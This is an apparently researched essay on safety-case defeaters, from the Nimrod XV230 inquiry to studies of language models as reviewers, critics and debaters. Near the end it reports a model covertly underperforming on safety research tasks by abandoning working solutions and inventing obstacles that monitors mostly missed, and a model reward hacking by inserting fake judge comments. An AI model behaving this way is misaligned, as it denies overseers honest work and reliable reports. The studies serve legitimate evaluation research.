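The loss of Nimrod XV230 in 2006 is a well-documented example of people treating a known doubt as settled. The aircraft had just refuelled in the air over Afghanistan when the crew received a fire warning. It exploded six minutes later, killing all 14 people on board (Haddon-Cave, 2013, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*). Fuel had leaked onto a pipe that could reach 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't get to and that had no automatic fire suppression.

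Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to its executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the aircraft's safety case. A project team at the Ministry of Defence, the customer, carried out the third phase, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the inquiry's report quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

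BAE Systems had listed the fire hazard as H73 but had not assessed it properly, leaving it both "Open" and "Unclassified". Of all the hazards on the list, 40% were open and 30% were unclassified (H73 counts in both figures). For many of these hazards, BAE Systems had only vaguely recommended "further work".

Four things then happened to the open hazards:

- **Handover:** at meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task. The inquiry found that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open.
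- **The customer's approval:** the ministry's project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully.
- **The adviser's approval:** QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of the reports.
- **Reclassification:** the project team later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". The inquiry called the basis for these ratings "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic".

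In Assurance 2.0 terms, H73 was an unresolved defeater to the claim that the aircraft's hazards were under control. Because of how the handover was done, the people who had to decide what to do about H73 didn't know this. The "Tolerable" rating then made H73 look like a residual doubt, but it lacked the sound risk assessment that a residual doubt requires, so the defeater was wrongly closed.

The safety case left some things out entirely. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, says it never addressed the lack of fire suppression in that part of the aircraft. Nimrods had also leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s. The people at the base that operated them were the most likely to know how the ageing aircraft behaved in service, but very few of them knew the safety case existed, and none had helped to write it.

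In November 2004, a duct in the same hot-air system ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. That gave evaluators at least one good occasion to reopen the question, as work on the safety case continued for another four months. The inquiry thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call", and that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230.

An inquiry like this can establish how people closed a doubt, but not how often this happens. Investigators look closely at a safety case after a disaster, and other cases with just as many open hazards may never have led to one. It is also easier to see that H73 deserved attention after it destroyed an aircraft. But some of the failures could be recognised without hindsight, since QinetiQ could have known before the accident that it had not read the reports.

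Doubts can also get lost without any deception. Gohar and colleagues point out that people change jobs and take their knowledge with them, which makes it hard to revisit the reasoning behind an old defeater. In their experience with safety-critical systems, poor records of defeaters become more expensive and riskier as the system changes. They give no figures for how often this happens.

### Checks that pass either way

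Four years of work on the Nimrod made people more confident in the aircraft without making it any safer. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) use the term "probative blindness" for this problem, in which safety activities can provide assurance even where it is unwarranted. They see it both in the history of accidents and in everyday safety work.

QinetiQ's signature was supposed to be evidence that BAE Systems had done the work properly. By the test described earlier, a result is evidence for a claim to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone who signs without reading the reports is as likely to sign bad work as good work, so the signature should not have changed anyone's confidence. In practice it did, because the people who relied on it assumed that QinetiQ had checked.

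Audits can have the same weakness. Haddon-Cave complains that audits of military safety cases tended to examine process rather than substance. He cites evidence from a former railway inspector to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, who said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. An audit that only checked that a hazard log existed would have passed the Nimrod's log, including H73.

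Haddon-Cave also recommends a list of traps by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York. One is a diagram with the claim that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and a reference to the hazard log for support. The log may contain entries showing that some of the mitigations work only partly, which a reviewer can't learn from the diagram alone, however carefully she reads it.

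A blind check for the drone would confirm that every defeater card has something written under "mitigation". The sensor card would pass whether the camera limit solved the whole problem or none of it. Flying the drone in cloud is a better check because the drone could fail. The team can sort its planned reviews in advance by asking which result of each review would keep the objection open. If nobody can name such a result, the review may still help keep records in order, but it shouldn't count as evidence that the objection is closed.

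### Does writing down the doubts help?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has made probably the best-known objection to safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias as one of the main problems she sees. People whose task is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and they can usually find some. According to Habli and colleagues, Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, went beyond the usual complaints about cost and suggested that safety cases might do harm. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, reject some criticisms of the method but consider this one credible.

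MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the Nimrod to illustrate a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it so. Haddon-Cave also thought safety cases had become self-fulfilling, because they argued that equipment was safe instead of examining why it might not be. But he didn't want to abolish them. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases" and having the armed forces write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the equipment. In 2017, he told an audience of nuclear engineers that safety cases were "invaluable" when people used them properly.

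*Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a 2014 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, describes companies that presented the same evidence about the same equipment to regulators who require a safety case and to civil aviation regulators who don't. It reports noticing no difference in how assessors approached the two. It does say that some rules encourage confirmation bias, such as a weak standard for accepting software because it has already been used elsewhere. The people responsible for the Nimrod made a similar inference from the aircraft's 30 years of flying. The message is one person's impression, but it raises a fair question about whether the bias comes from safety cases or from wanting approval, which developers do under any system.

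Supporters of defeaters accept much of Leveson's objection. Barrett and colleagues call writing a safety case an example of motivated reasoning, and they expect overconfidence, groupthink and deference to authority to affect it too. They propose adding a negative part to the case, in which people search systematically for anything that would call the argument into question. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* likewise recommends that a case examine why the system may be unsafe. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is more pessimistic and says researchers have shown that producing a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

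The reply is plausible, but its supporters haven't backed it with a controlled comparison. Barrett and colleagues base their case for it on general psychological research on bias. In the interviews by Diemert and colleagues, 12 of the 19 practitioners had used defeaters and generally found them valuable. This is encouraging, but it is their opinion of their own work. A direct test would give two similar groups of reviewers the same flawed argument, have only one group search for defeaters, and count the flaws each group missed.

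The Nimrod case also suggests a limit to the reply. A hazard list is already a list of reasons why an aircraft might be unsafe, and H73 was on it, but H73 was mishandled after it was recorded. Confirmation bias can affect that stage as easily as the search for objections, since a team that wants approval has the same motive to accept a weak answer as to overlook an objection. Such a team may also prefer to record the objections it already knows how to answer.

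Haddon-Cave's remedy for too much agreement is "Mr Awkward at the back of the room", who asks the unwelcome question when everyone else at a safety meeting feels comfortable. QinetiQ could have filled this role on the Nimrod project, where its job was to give independent advice. But it sent somebody inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting, and its representatives asked no intelligent questions about the open hazards.

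## How well do AI reviewers find defeaters and judge the answers to them?

Language models can produce awkward questions far more cheaply than an outside adviser like QinetiQ, and they can read every page of a long safety case. It's less clear that they would have helped with hazard H73, because the Nimrod's developers already had that hazard on their list. A reviewer can be good at finding objections and bad at judging the answers, so it helps to separate three tasks. For the drone, they would look like this:

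- **Proposing a defeater:** pointing out that cloud, as well as glare, can make the sensors disagree.
- **Assessing the argument:** judging how clear and complete the reasoning is, for example by noticing that a claim about flying in cloud has no evidence beneath it.
- **Deciding whether an answer settles a defeater:** working out that the limit on the camera mount deals with glare on some drones and leaves the rest of the objection open.

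Most published studies test models on proposing defeaters. A large 2025 study tests them on assessing arguments, and none of the studies discussed here tests them on deciding. Gohar and colleagues also noted in June 2026 that work on defeaters, with or without language models, has concentrated on finding them while developers first build a case. They call reviewing a finished case an overlooked use of defeaters.

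### Proposing defeaters

The early tests are now mainly of historical interest because the models were well behind those of late 2026. Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, 22 questions about eliminative argumentation. Some covered the rules of the notation, and others asked for samples, such as a claim with a rebutting defeater. Two researchers rated the answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average was 1.40, which the team compares to a grade of A. Knowing what a defeater is doesn't guarantee that a model can find one in a real case, and the team left that test for later.

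Gohar and Lutz (2024), in *CoDefeater*, tested the even older GPT-3.5 on real cases. They told the model to act as an expert safety analyst, gave it one claim at a time with no other information about the system, and asked for every defeater it could find. They compared its output with defeaters that people had written: 103 from the Large Hadron Collider case and 20 from an argument that a small drone has enough battery charge for its mission.

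GPT-3.5 fully matched more than half of the human defeaters and partly matched more than a third. It completely missed 17, or about 14%. Many of the missed defeaters were doubts about an assumption the claim didn't state. In the collider, for example, the protection system diverts the beam if it loses a 10 MHz signal. The engineers had asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, since another signal of similar frequency might be mistaken for it and keep the beam running. GPT-3.5 produced no objection of this kind.

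Gohar and Lutz kept asking the model for more defeaters to the battery claim and got five new ones that they considered feasible. One was that the drone might use extra power dodging interference such as bird attacks, which do happen. The model also produced far-fetched suggestions, including some about budget constraints. Gohar and Lutz report how many of the human defeaters the model found but not how many of its own suggestions were useless, so we can't tell how many an engineer would have to read to find a good one.

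A later study, *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025), used GPT-4 to generate 171 defeaters for parts of two assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control (317 elements) and the other for the collider (506 elements). Each defeater had to state what the problem was, where in the argument it lay and why it mattered. About 52% were concrete on all three points. Only about 5% were beyond repair, for instance because they were irrelevant or incoherent.

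Eight practitioners then used the tool while developing their own assurance cases, and they adopted about 32% of its suggestions. About 30% of the defeaters came only from the model and about 23% only from the practitioners. The practitioners thought the tool was especially useful as a check after their own first pass.

Reading three suggestions to get one worth keeping is reasonable if each takes a minute. But the adoption rate doesn't show that the adopted defeaters were important, or that the practitioners were right to reject the others.

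Viger argues that a false defeater is fairly harmless because it creates false doubt rather than false confidence, and at worst leads to too much caution. This is true of a single defeater that someone investigates properly. But in Assurance 2.0, as Barrett and colleagues note, a case with open defeaters is incomplete, so a team that receives 171 new defeaters shortly before a deadline has a strong incentive to close them quickly. If most of the first fifty turn out to be worthless, the team may also dismiss the fifty-first without much thought.

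*People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025) describes a smaller trial that raised similar worries. Bloomfield gave ChatGPT and Gemini Pro a report from an engineering project called Hardens and asked them to extract its claims and suggest defeaters. Both listed much the same main risks, such as unsound tools and incomplete requirements. Gemini also listed weaknesses in the assurance case itself, and ChatGPT mentioned gaps in the records that link one document to another.

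Neither model found the defeater that Bloomfield considered key, although both found the general class it belonged to. That is some help to an engineer who knows the system and can work out the specific problem. But a general objection such as "the sensors might all fail together" is hard to answer on its own, because it applies to almost any drone. A team can test a more specific objection, such as that cloud makes this drone's sensors disagree.

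Bloomfield also used the overlap between the two lists to estimate how many defeaters were still missing, the way ecologists estimate an animal population from two catches. He estimated a total of around 70 defeaters from a list of about 40, and around 30 from the 20 most important. He calls this speculative. The true totals could be much higher because the two models were probably trained on much of the same text.

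Bloomfield's other concerns are about the people using the models. They may be swamped by suggestions, or scrutinise the case less because a model has already reviewed it. He found the process "somewhat addictive" and warned that it can displace actual thinking. He thinks much of the value of a safety case comes from the effort of understanding the system. A team that leaves this effort to a model could understand the risks less well, even if the document improves.

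### Does matching human defeaters show skill?

In early 2025, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman reviewed 14 works that proposed using language models for assurance cases and were not persuaded by them (*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*). Seven of the works were about writing arguments, six about proposing defeaters and four about translating arguments into formal logic, with some overlap. Only eight described a test of whether the idea worked.

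Four works tested a model's knowledge of notation. Graydon and Lehman object that the answers are in manuals available online, so they could have been in the model's training data. Six works tested whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had already written. These examples came from papers published before the models' training data ended, so they could have been in it too. A model that matches half the defeaters in the collider case may be good at analysing arguments, or its training data may have included material about the collider.

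They also doubt that the examples resemble real safety work. Most were small cases from academic papers, which leave out much of what aviation standards require. Some of the published defeaters were ordinary failure conditions, such as a loss of power, that a conventional safety analysis should find. The same is true of several new defeaters for the drone's battery, including a component failure that drains power and a long search for a lost GPS signal. These studies didn't test whether a search for defeaters finds problems that a good safety analysis misses.

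Graydon and Lehman's main point is that nobody knows how well people would check a model's argument, which is a different task from writing one. Supporters of automation often argue that it should help because humans make mistakes, but safety depends on how well the person and the model perform together. A model that finds more defeaters than an engineer could still make the overall result worse if she stops looking for them herself.

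They also suggest comparing language models with cheaper alternatives. If a model is useful because it has learned common patterns of objection, a printed checklist of those patterns might work just as well. They doubt that automation will save much, because it may reduce only the typing, and the hard part of assurance is the thinking.

Graydon and Lehman describe language models as repeating patterns from their training data without regard for truth, and expect them to struggle with unusual cases. This objection is much weaker for the models of late 2026, which can carry out long and original technical work. Bloomfield expected such a change, writing in 2025 that engineers had to justify using AI for now but might one day have to justify not using it. But the concern about supervision also applies to capable models, and may even grow as models improve, because people have less reason to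 check a tool that is usually right.

### Grading the proposed defeaters

If a model produces hundreds of defeaters, someone has to sort them, and experts disagree about which ones are good. Reviewers scored the three parts of each of the 171 defeaters (what, where and why) as 0 if missing or unacceptable, 1 if generic, and 2 if specific and reasonable. One of the collider defeaters was that the system relied totally on its beam loss monitors. It scored 2 for both the problem and its place in the argument, but 1 for the reason, which was only that the monitors might be faulty.

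In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) used Cohen's kappa to measure how closely two of the reviewers agreed. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Assurance case | What is wrong | Where it is | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.38 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Large Hadron Collider | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

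When rating why the cruise-control defeaters mattered, the two reviewers gave the same score to 42 out of 75, or 56%. Chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement, given how often each reviewer used each score. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can be low even when reviewers agree often if most items get the same score, as they did here, but 56% is poor agreement even without that correction.

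By contrast, the two researchers who compared GPT-3.5's defeaters with human ones agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.81. Checking whether two sentences make the same point is evidently easier than judging whether an objection is good. Deciding whether a developer has answered the objection is probably harder still. Expert opinion may therefore be an unreliable standard for testing AI reviewers.

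Rohlinger and colleagues tried to automate the scoring. Their program used BERT, a small language model from 2018, to turn each defeater into a list of numbers, and combined these with information about the defeater's place in the argument. They trained it mainly on defeaters that the two reviewers had scored alike and tested it on those they had scored differently. They report an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is the best possible score.

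This is less impressive than it sounds, because a score counted as correct if it matched either reviewer. For the two parts that the program learned to score, "what" and "why", both reviewers had given every test defeater a 1 or a 2, so whenever they disagreed, both 1 and 2 counted as correct. Judging by the published counts and kappas, a program that always answered 2 would have matched at least one reviewer on 83% to 96% of the test defeaters, depending on the case and the part. When Rohlinger and colleagues compared their preferred version with one reviewer at a time, its F1 scores were between 0.43 and 0.69.

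They also report that the program agreed with each reviewer more than the reviewers agreed with each other. But they chose the test defeaters because the reviewers disagreed about them, so almost any program would have produced the same result.

Even an accurate version would measure only how specific and reasonable a defeater looks. For example, "The drone's laser scanner fails in cloud" is specific and has an obvious reason behind it, but it would be irrelevant to a drone without a laser scanner.

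### Reviewing a whole argument

In November 2025, Yu and colleagues published a much larger test, in which language models had to review complete arguments. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all of which have since been overtaken. The models reviewed four published assurance cases against four criteria from a widely used standard:

- **Comprehension:** whether a reader can trace each claim to its evidence.
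- **Form:** whether the structure has errors, such as circular reasoning, duplicate labels or claims without support.
- **Expression:** whether the argument is complete, unambiguous and understandable.
- **Criticism:** whether the premises are convincing enough, and what defeaters there are.

Yu and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt. One only described the task, one added step-by-step instructions, and the last also included a finished review as an example. Running every combination five times produced 960 reviews. After agreeing on guidelines with a colleague, one researcher rated all the reviews from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for informativeness, coherence and usefulness. Coherence mainly meant an absence of invented or nonsensical content.

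Instructions made a large difference. With the basic prompt, the models' average ratings over all measures were between 2.9 and 3.6. With the instructions and the example, they improved to between about 2.0 and 2.5, and DeepSeek-R1 did best. The ratings for the criticism task, which is the closest to finding defeaters, are more revealing. These are for the prompt with the example:

| Model | Informativeness | Coherence | Usefulness |
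|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1 | 2.15 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.15 |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.2 | 2.35 | 3.55 |

The reviews' explanations of their criticisms were nearly perfect in concreteness, but the same researcher found the reviews only moderately useful. A developer who judged them by their detail would have greatly overrated them.

Some of the failures were basic. One case, for a pump that delivers pain relief, had two claims both labelled G3. The claim that the pump's designers had dealt with overinfusion had no support, but the claim about underinfusion had evidence. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported the unsupported claim, while Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly reported that the underinfusion claim also lacked support. Other reviews referred to nonexistent parts of an argument or offered advice too generic to act on.

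The models also criticised developers for gaps in documents that the models had not been given. The cases mentioned these documents, but Yu and colleagues couldn't supply them because they weren't public. A reviewer can reasonably ask for a missing document, but treating its absence as a flaw in the argument is a mistake, and it irritates developers who have the document.

For residual doubt, the most worrying failure was that all four models missed some claims with no support at all, and sometimes missed every such claim in a case. An unsupported claim is an open doubt, and ordinary software can find it by checking which boxes in the diagram have nothing beneath them. It would make sense to use such software for that check and language models for questions of meaning.

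The four models gave similar average verdicts, mostly close to the middle of the scale, but rarely agreed on individual cases. A version of kappa for several raters ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 and was negative in nine of twelve comparisons. With only four cases, these figures are rough. Still, the verdict a team received might have depended on which model it asked.

Yu and colleagues had no answer key, so they couldn't measure what share of the serious flaws the models found. They conclude that the models can help human reviewers but not replace them, which was fair for the models of early 2025. Current models would probably avoid many of the clerical errors, such as the confusion over duplicate labels. It is harder to guess whether their criticisms would also be more useful, and the 2025 ratings are not enough to tell.

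### Deciding whether an answer is enough

In 2024, Gohar and Lutz left a further question for future research, which was whether a model can judge if the evidence adequately addresses a defeater. Later studies have not answered it. They had models raise objections or comment on arguments, but none tested whether a model shown an objection and the developers' answer could judge if the objection should stay open.

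Judging whether a defeater has been answered takes information that the models in these studies didn't have. In Yu and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-R1 produced the defeater that a self-driving system's test logs might not cover both its design and its operation. The objection is sensible, but resolving it requires the logs, and a model that had them would still have to judge whether the tests were thorough enough. Without the logs, it should leave the defeater open. For the drone, a model would need to read the flight records, notice that they don't cover flights in cloud with the camera limit fitted, and split the objection instead of giving all of it one status.

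Language models can lose small qualifications that matter a great deal in safety claims. Bloomfield had Gemini Pro turn 285 claims from real safety cases into a simple logical form and then back into English. The meaning was altered or lost in 36 of them, about 13%. For instance, "Internal and external non-nominal conditions" came back without "internal and external". If a model dropped "with the camera limit" from the claim that glare causes no missed aircraft on drones with the camera limit, a logic program would treat the glare problem as solved on every drone.

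Translating the logical form back into English catches only some of these errors. If the first translation is wrong and the second is faithful to it, the result can look consistent. Someone still has to compare the logical form with the original claim, at least for claims used to close a defeater.

Models might also help people decide when to reopen a doubt. Viger describes giving a language model an assurance case and a planned change to the system, then asking which parts of the case the change affects. In early tests this worked for very constrained changes, such as correcting typing errors or swapping one standard pattern of argument for another. Wider tests were still under way in May 2025. Viger warns that the model may list irrelevant parts or omit critical ones. Omissions are more dangerous, because nobody would have a reason to look again at a defeater that should be reopened.

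None of these studies tested whether an AI reviewer will close a defeater because the answer is well written. Wen and colleagues found that training models for approval made people accept more wrong answers, but they didn't test AI judges. A direct test would give a model the same weak answer in two versions, one plain and one confident and polished, and compare the verdicts. Without such a test, it seems unwise to assume that style doesn't affect AI reviewers. The risk may be greater if the developers used a model similar to the reviewer to write the answer, since the two could share blind spots.

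Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they guess when they don't know a fact, which gives some indirect evidence on whether current models will leave a question open. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The models ran at different effort settings, so small differences may not mean much, but the gap between 4% and 59% is very large.

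These percentages are shares of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. If a model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% means it gives about twelve wrong answers and admits ignorance about eight times. At a rate of 4%, it would give about one wrong answer and admit ignorance about nineteen times.

A model that guesses when it doesn't know a fact might also guess whether a test report settles a defeater. But recalling a fact is different from weighing an argument with the evidence at hand, and a model could be cautious about one and careless about the other. A low guessing rate also isn't enough to make a model a useful reviewer, because one that left every defeater open would never guess but wouldn't help anyone finish a safety case. Still, two of the strongest models guessed most often, so a safety team choosing a reviewer has reason to look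 at more than a model's general ability.

A model may also put less effort into a review than it could. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when framed as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

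The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, which were not reviews of safety cases. Some involved work such as teaching models to evade monitoring. Checking a drone's safety case is unlikely to raise such doubts, but reviewing the controls on another AI system might. OpenAI didn't find the exact cause, so it is hard to say which kinds of review are affected.

OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, so a team using an AI reviewer might miss it too. A short list of defeaters could mean that the argument is sound or that the model barely looked for problems. An easy check is to submit the same argument twice, once as a safety review and once as routine technical editing, to see whether the model finds fewer problems in the safety review.

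## Can reviewers be trained or tested to keep unanswered doubts open?

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether human or AI reviewers of a safety case keep a defeater open until the developers have answered it. The closest tests come from scientific peer review, in which a reviewer raises concerns and the authors reply. In other experiments, models criticise mathematics or code, or people judge debates. The tasks in these experiments have definite right answers, which safety arguments usually lack, so the evidence is indirect.

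### Has the reply answered the reviewer?

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes Rebuttal Bench, a set of ten tasks. Each task gives a model the reviewers' comments on a real scientific paper and the authors' reply. The model has to divide the comments into separate concerns and mark each one as resolved, partially resolved, not resolved or deflected. A concern is deflected if the reply to it is fluent and polite but adds nothing.

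In one task, a reviewer wanted proof that certain brain cells in mice connect to the spinal cord, ideally by tracing backwards from the spinal cord to the cells. The researchers traced outwards from the cells instead, and admitted that they couldn't make the muscle recordings the reviewer had also requested. The answer key marks two concerns as partially resolved and one as not resolved, although the reviewer had written that the answers were satisfactory. The instructions forbid the model to treat the reviewer's satisfaction as proof that the concerns were resolved.

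Claude Opus 5 averaged 65.9 out of 100 on the ten tasks, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 averaged 43.5. The rubric also rewards accurate quotation and a good description of the missing evidence. In the brain-cell task, choosing the right statuses earns 2 of the 8.5 available points. A model could also lose marks by objecting to a good reply, so the scores don't measure how often a model wrongly closed a concern.

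The tasks have other weaknesses as a test. Muse Spark itself wrote them and their answer keys, under detailed human direction. Li and colleagues selected the version on which Muse Spark scored lowest among those that passed the quality checks, so the scores probably exaggerate how badly models do on ordinary replies. The key may also be wrong where it contradicts the original reviewer, who may have decided that the paper didn't need the missing experiment.

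In *LLM-REVal* (2025), an AI reviewer gave AI-written papers higher scores after revision. People then checked 22 of the papers and found improvements in 81 of the 174 issues that editing could have fixed, or about 47%. *LLM-REVal* treats this as support for the higher scores. But the other 93 issues had not improved, and an improvement doesn't necessarily settle an issue, so a higher overall score is poor evidence that the revisions answered the objections.

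*ActReview* (2026) is more encouraging. It describes a model that learned to write reviews partly from authors' rebuttals, and so might have learned to accept whatever authors say. Of 50 hard cases, the model extended an incomplete rebuttal in 46%, rejected an inadequate one in 20%, and followed a sufficient one in 28%. However, it was proposing revisions, not deciding whether to close a concern, so these figures don't include a rate of wrong closures.

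Patent examiners and applicants also exchange objections and replies. *PatRe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 480 patent files and asked models to write the examiner's next report. Even the best models matched the examiner's decision only about half the time. The study used fairly weak models, such as GPT-5-mini, and its results combine first reports with later ones, so they can't show whether a persuasive reply from the applicant changed a model's verdict.

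### Teaching models to find faults

The best-known early attempt to train a critic is CriticGPT, which OpenAI built from a GPT-4 model. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code and describe each one (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained the model on these rankings. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

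Planting bugs gave the raters something definite to look for. Without planted bugs, they agreed less about which critique was better, and the resulting critics performed much worse.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, people who saw its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem seriously lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw no critique gave such low ratings only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had picked out as faulty.

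Critiques that made more points caught more bugs, but they also included more trivial or invented points. Contractors working with the critic made fewer such points than the critic alone, but more than contractors working without it.

A critic can look accurate while missing most faults. An early version of the model in *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) correctly accepted 98.8% of right answers but caught only 11.4% of wrong ones. About 27% of the answers were wrong, so its overall accuracy was around 75%, compared with about 73% for a model that accepted every answer. Rewarding accurate critiques brought the rate at which the model reported errors much closer to the true error rate.

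*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) gives examples of AI reviewers approving a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one. The weakest reviewer approved an answer of 6 to a mathematics problem whose correct answer was 133, after restating the faulty reasoning in polished language. Another reviewer rejected a correct answer of 17 with a confident but mistaken argument, and the model that had solved the problem then changed its answer to 7. These examples were chosen for clarity, so they don't show how common such mistakes are.

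### How rewards can distort a review

Rewarding approval encourages answers that sound right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. When the judge's approval was the only reward, approval kept rising after the answers started to get worse. The model learned to write authoritatively and to insert fake comments from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these comments.

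A reviewer trained on developers' approval would probably also learn to close defeaters with plausible explanations, because developers who want their system approved will tend to rate those above defeaters left open. Wen and colleagues' experiments on approval training suggest the same.

Rewarding objections has the opposite problem. Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic to persuade the judge that solutions were wrong. Early in training it often conceded when it found no error, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. Some of its objections identified real gaps, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. When the judge was weaker, the critic invented quotations. Without a word limit, it won nearly every time by writing at length.

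Rewarding the number of objections would probably be worse, because a trivial objection would count as much as a serious one. Even so, the critic in this experiment helped the solver reach a peak accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% under approval alone, and stay near that peak. Poor objections may be acceptable when a machine reads them, but a safety team would have to answer each one.

Instructions alone can produce needless objections. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes a student's request for brutally honest criticism, which an AI agent saved as a note. When the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, later reviewed a sound business argument, it claimed the argument was flawed when given any of ten versions of the note, but in none of ten runs without a note. A team that tells its AI reviewer to be harsh may therefore get a long list of defeaters that reflects the instruction more than the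 safety case.

A model trained to agree with experts also learns to overlook what they overlook, although expert agreement seems a safer reward. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) presents 951 hand-rated critiques of arguments on subjects such as ethics and AI safety. When raters disagreed strongly, they discussed the case, and sometimes one had overlooked a point the other had noticed. One person provided 946 of the 1,458 ratings, so a model trained on the dataset would mostly learn her judgement.

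Expert ratings can still expose clear mistakes. One argument in the dataset is meant to derive a moral conclusion from two facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Claude Opus 4 rated the strength of this critique 0.9 out of 1, but three experts rated it 0, 0 and 0.1, presumably because the first premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. A better critique attacks the second premise.

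Cooper and colleagues warn that a model could score well on their dataset without judging the arguments. The long critiques they wrote themselves are almost always strong, while those written by models are more often weak, so a model could learn to rate a critique by its author's style.

Researchers have also rewarded critics for what happens after the criticism. In *Critique-RL* (2025), rewarding a critic only through the revised answer made it more aggressive, which helped to correct wrong answers but risked spoiling right ones. *ReCrit* (2026) therefore scores the outcomes separately:

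| Answer before criticism | Answer after criticism | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |

Separating the outcomes is sensible, but these weights wouldn't suit a safety review. A wrong answer that stays wrong resembles a wrongly closed defeater, yet its penalty is only a tenth of the penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

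*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) adds a check on relevance. A critique is kept for training only if the revised answer is correct and the critique gave useful guidance. This excludes vague comments that happened to precede a correction. But like *ReCrit*, the method requires someone to know the right answer, and a safety team seldom does.

The mix of training examples also matters. In *Critique to Verify* (2025), a model trained on unbalanced data began to label nearly every solution incorrect. Training on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions fixed this.

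Better criticism also doesn't guarantee better work overall. *Critique-Coder* (2025) reports that mixing critique training with ordinary training improved a model's programming, while critique training alone did worse than ordinary training.

### Debate in front of a judge

In a debate, two AI models argue for different answers, or one criticises the other's answer, and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. The hope is that a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone will recognise it once one of the debaters points it out.

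*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The debates covered little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

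This is a real benefit, but more than 40% of the judges still chose the wrong answer after a debate. Weaker AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though this drop could be due to chance.

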